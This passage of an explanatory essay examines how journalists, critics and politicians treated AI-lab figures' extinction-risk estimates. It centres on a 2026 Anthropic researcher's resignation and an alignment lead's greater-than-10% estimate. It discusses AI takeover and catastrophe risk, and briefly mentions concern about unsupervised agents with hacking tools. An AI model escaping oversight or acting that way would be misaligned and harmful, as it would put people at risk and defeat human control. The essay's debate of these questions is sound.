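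Altman has already said that nobody should take a 10% risk. If he gave a range, such as 0.1–3%, it would still be a guess, but it would show how far below 10% he thinks the risk is, and that Amodei's estimate is at least three times his.

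## How have the press, critics and politicians treated the numbers from AI companies?

When OpenAI's board made Emmett Shear interim chief executive in November 2023, journalists went back to the podcast on which he had given his p(doom) of 5–50%. 404 Media quoted it in an article whose headline was about Shear having once been a character in Harry Potter fan fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the story, so both details linked Shear to Yudkowsky's circle. The number was part of a profile of an unusual man, and few readers would have taken it as a warning about OpenAI.

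Axios' 2025 column *What if they're right?* took Amodei's and Musk's figures at face value and asked, "Would you get on a plane at those odds?" It also asked whether readers would build such a plane and let other people board it. It reported that at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, which seemed too many to dismiss as outliers.

Comparing AI to a plane with a 10% chance of crashing makes the risk easy to grasp, because at that rate an airport with 500 departures a day would lose 50 aircraft a day. AI is worse in one respect, since a nervous passenger can stay at home but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. The comparison also makes refusing look safer than it may be, because a company that won't build powerful AI may leave the work to a rival.

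### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, reproduced a post in which he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives softened this in the press while admitting their fear in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not be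 making such decisions alone.

Coxon's warning, as these accounts quote it, included a deadline but no probability. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two colleagues supported the account. One of them, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

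Commentators soon conflated the two statements. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, described Hubinger's figure as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, and Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, attributed the 10% to Coxon as well. Hubinger's figure covers the decade ending in 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

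*I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's official statement to CBS said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Amodei went much further, publishing an essay on 12 September that called on the industry to slow down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo noticed that they disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought safety might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

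Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing. It also used another aviation analogy, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. This analogy is closer than the 2025 version because Hubinger works on safety and was talking about systems that do not exist yet. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not told people what to do. The complaint is fair if she meant ordinary readers, who cannot impose a ban.

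### How the public reacted

Coxon's first post drew over 110 million views within days and 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Paddo thinks the difference was that colleagues who still worked at the companies confirmed what Coxon said. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing, since Americans had turned against data centres that spring. He also suggests an "availability cascade", the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for a claim seeming more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the huge audience is not evidence for or against what Coxon said.

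It is hard to tell what the audience concluded. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Those answers concern local nuisances and bills, and do not show whether Hubinger's 10% changed anyone's mind. The post received about one like for every 214 views, and a like can express agreement, alarm or interest. An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that the risk is "10%", that it is "serious", or neither, and then compare how worried each group was and which policies it supported.

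### Politicians

Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on it, and Axios reported that he was convening senators the following week for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Sanders had been working on legislation before Coxon resigned, so the thread mainly drew attention to a view he already held.

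President Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax in a series of posts on 14 September. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he was pushing back against Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had called for more government oversight. The posts do not appear to be a reply to Hubinger's estimate. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quoted him mocking the idea of robots "marching into our Cities" and comparing such fears to warnings about climate change. In these remarks, he mainly opposed regulation and dismissed the danger that people were using to justify it, but he did not argue that the probability was low.

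The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, connected the president's posts to a story already popular among his Silicon Valley allies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the September alarm was a "psyop" timed for the elections.

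### False precision

Shendruk, who writes a newsletter about data, calls a p(doom) figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Unlike the risk of a plane crash, it can't be calculated from past cases, and she thinks averaging experts' estimates doesn't help because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, writes that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He wants researchers to explain the dangers without giving numbers.

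But people have to decide what to do about AI, and any decision implies some view of the odds. A government that spends nothing on preventing catastrophe is acting as if the risk were tiny, even if no official has stated a percentage. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × about 8.2 billion). This calculation requires a guess about how much difference mathematicians can make, but not an exact p(doom). Even Gold concedes that such probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs.

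The critics have a stronger case against the way the numbers reach the public. Hubinger's post gave a percentage without the reasoning behind it, so nobody could say which step they disputed. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, proposes breaking the risk into parts:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what people could lose, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI helps a group to release an engineered virus, and a 20% chance that such a virus would kill everyone. They would put the chance of extinction by this route at 10%, and a virologist could object that the 20% figure is far too high. Benthall complains that much of the relevant knowledge belongs to fields like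 virology, in which AI researchers are not experts. He also points out that if such a virus is possible, someone might eventually design it without AI. Even so, a ten-year delay could matter a great deal if vaccines improved in the meantime.

### Marketing

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings double as advertising, because investors are drawn to a technology powerful enough to end the world. The timing in September was convenient for Anthropic, which was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

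Many industry executives play down the risks, which they would have less reason to do if fear were good for sales. Huang, whose company has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other, calls the risks overblown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. The warnings also predate the products. Shane Legg gave his 5–50% in 2011, and Altman made his remark about the end of the world before OpenAI existed. The September alarm doesn't seem to have pleased investors either, since ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the prospect of a slower AI build-out.

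Coxon is unlikely to have been promoting Anthropic. He left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, according to paddo, and wrote in the thread that it was "not a marketing stunt". Sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. He had evidently planned the publicity, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had.

These replies are evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger. They are weaker evidence against Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still impress a buyer. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport has come to think that the companies are sincere, but he does not find this reassuring. He thinks their commitment to futurist ideas explains more of their irresponsible behaviour than the share sales do.

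### Spreading fear

Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, begins his criticism by confessing that in his first year at university, he and some friends told a room full of students that a virus was spreading through their machines. The students panicked and switched off their computers, and some lost their work just before finals. Cantrill thinks AI researchers are abusing the same kind of trust on a far larger scale. He argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would kill everyone. He also doubts that AI could do so, because in his view intelligence alone cannot act on the physical world, and AI works through machines that people have built and can control.

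In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport objects to companies that solemnly describe the harm their models will do while acting helpless to prevent it. He thinks the real concern is agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run for days without supervision, which is a much narrower problem than "AI". He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue, so talk of AI in general conceals a choice they are making.

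The best answer to both men is that silence would mislead people. If Hubinger believes the risk is above 10% and says only that safety is a priority, the public will have a false idea of what Anthropic's specialists think. Amodei made a similar point when he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). The prank is a poor comparison because Cantrill knew there was no virus. A student who suspected one should have spoken up and explained why. Cantrill's request for evidence is more reasonable than his request for restraint.

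Some critics worry more about distraction than about panic. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the extinction claims will miss other real risks, such as economic upheaval. Shendruk cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including a scam in which criminals used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Lawmakers have limited time, so debate about extinction could crowd out such cases. The remedies partly overlap, though, since testing whether a model helps hackers is useful against both ordinary crime and catastrophe.

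### Building it anyway

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states a fourth objection in its title. On this view, a company leader who gives a p(doom) number is admitting wrongdoing. Newport likewise accused Anthropic's researchers of describing a weapon of mass destruction and then declaring they had no interest in stopping.

Amodei's defence is partly personal. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years, and he told a podcast in 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He thinks AI could bring many such cures forward. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argued that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian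 powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic was meant to be a "middle way", a successful company that would push its rivals to compete on safety. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to.

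If the chance of catastrophe would be 25% without Anthropic and is 20% with it, Anthropic is right to exist, even though 20% is alarming. But if its success makes competitors hurry and the chance rises to 30%, the company is making things worse. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% doesn't show which case is true, because it is an estimate of the total risk, and his defence of the company depends on how much Anthropic changes that risk.

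Coxon left because he no longer accepted this defence. He wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so feel they must build the technology themselves. But staff at every frontier lab can reason the same way, and then they all race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

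### An outsider's attempt to judge

Gowers, who had no stake in an AI company, took up the question in 2026. His fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he should be.

Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had a motive to dismiss the danger, as other outsiders probably do, while critics often suspect insiders of having a motive to exaggerate it.

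He pictures the debate in layers. The first is the objections that occur to anyone at once, the second is the standard replies, the third is the answers to those replies, and so on. When he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill people. He now thinks he offered little more than first-layer arguments. In his October essay, he hoped to show readers who dismiss the risk for such reasons that there are replies they need to answer. He wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular position.
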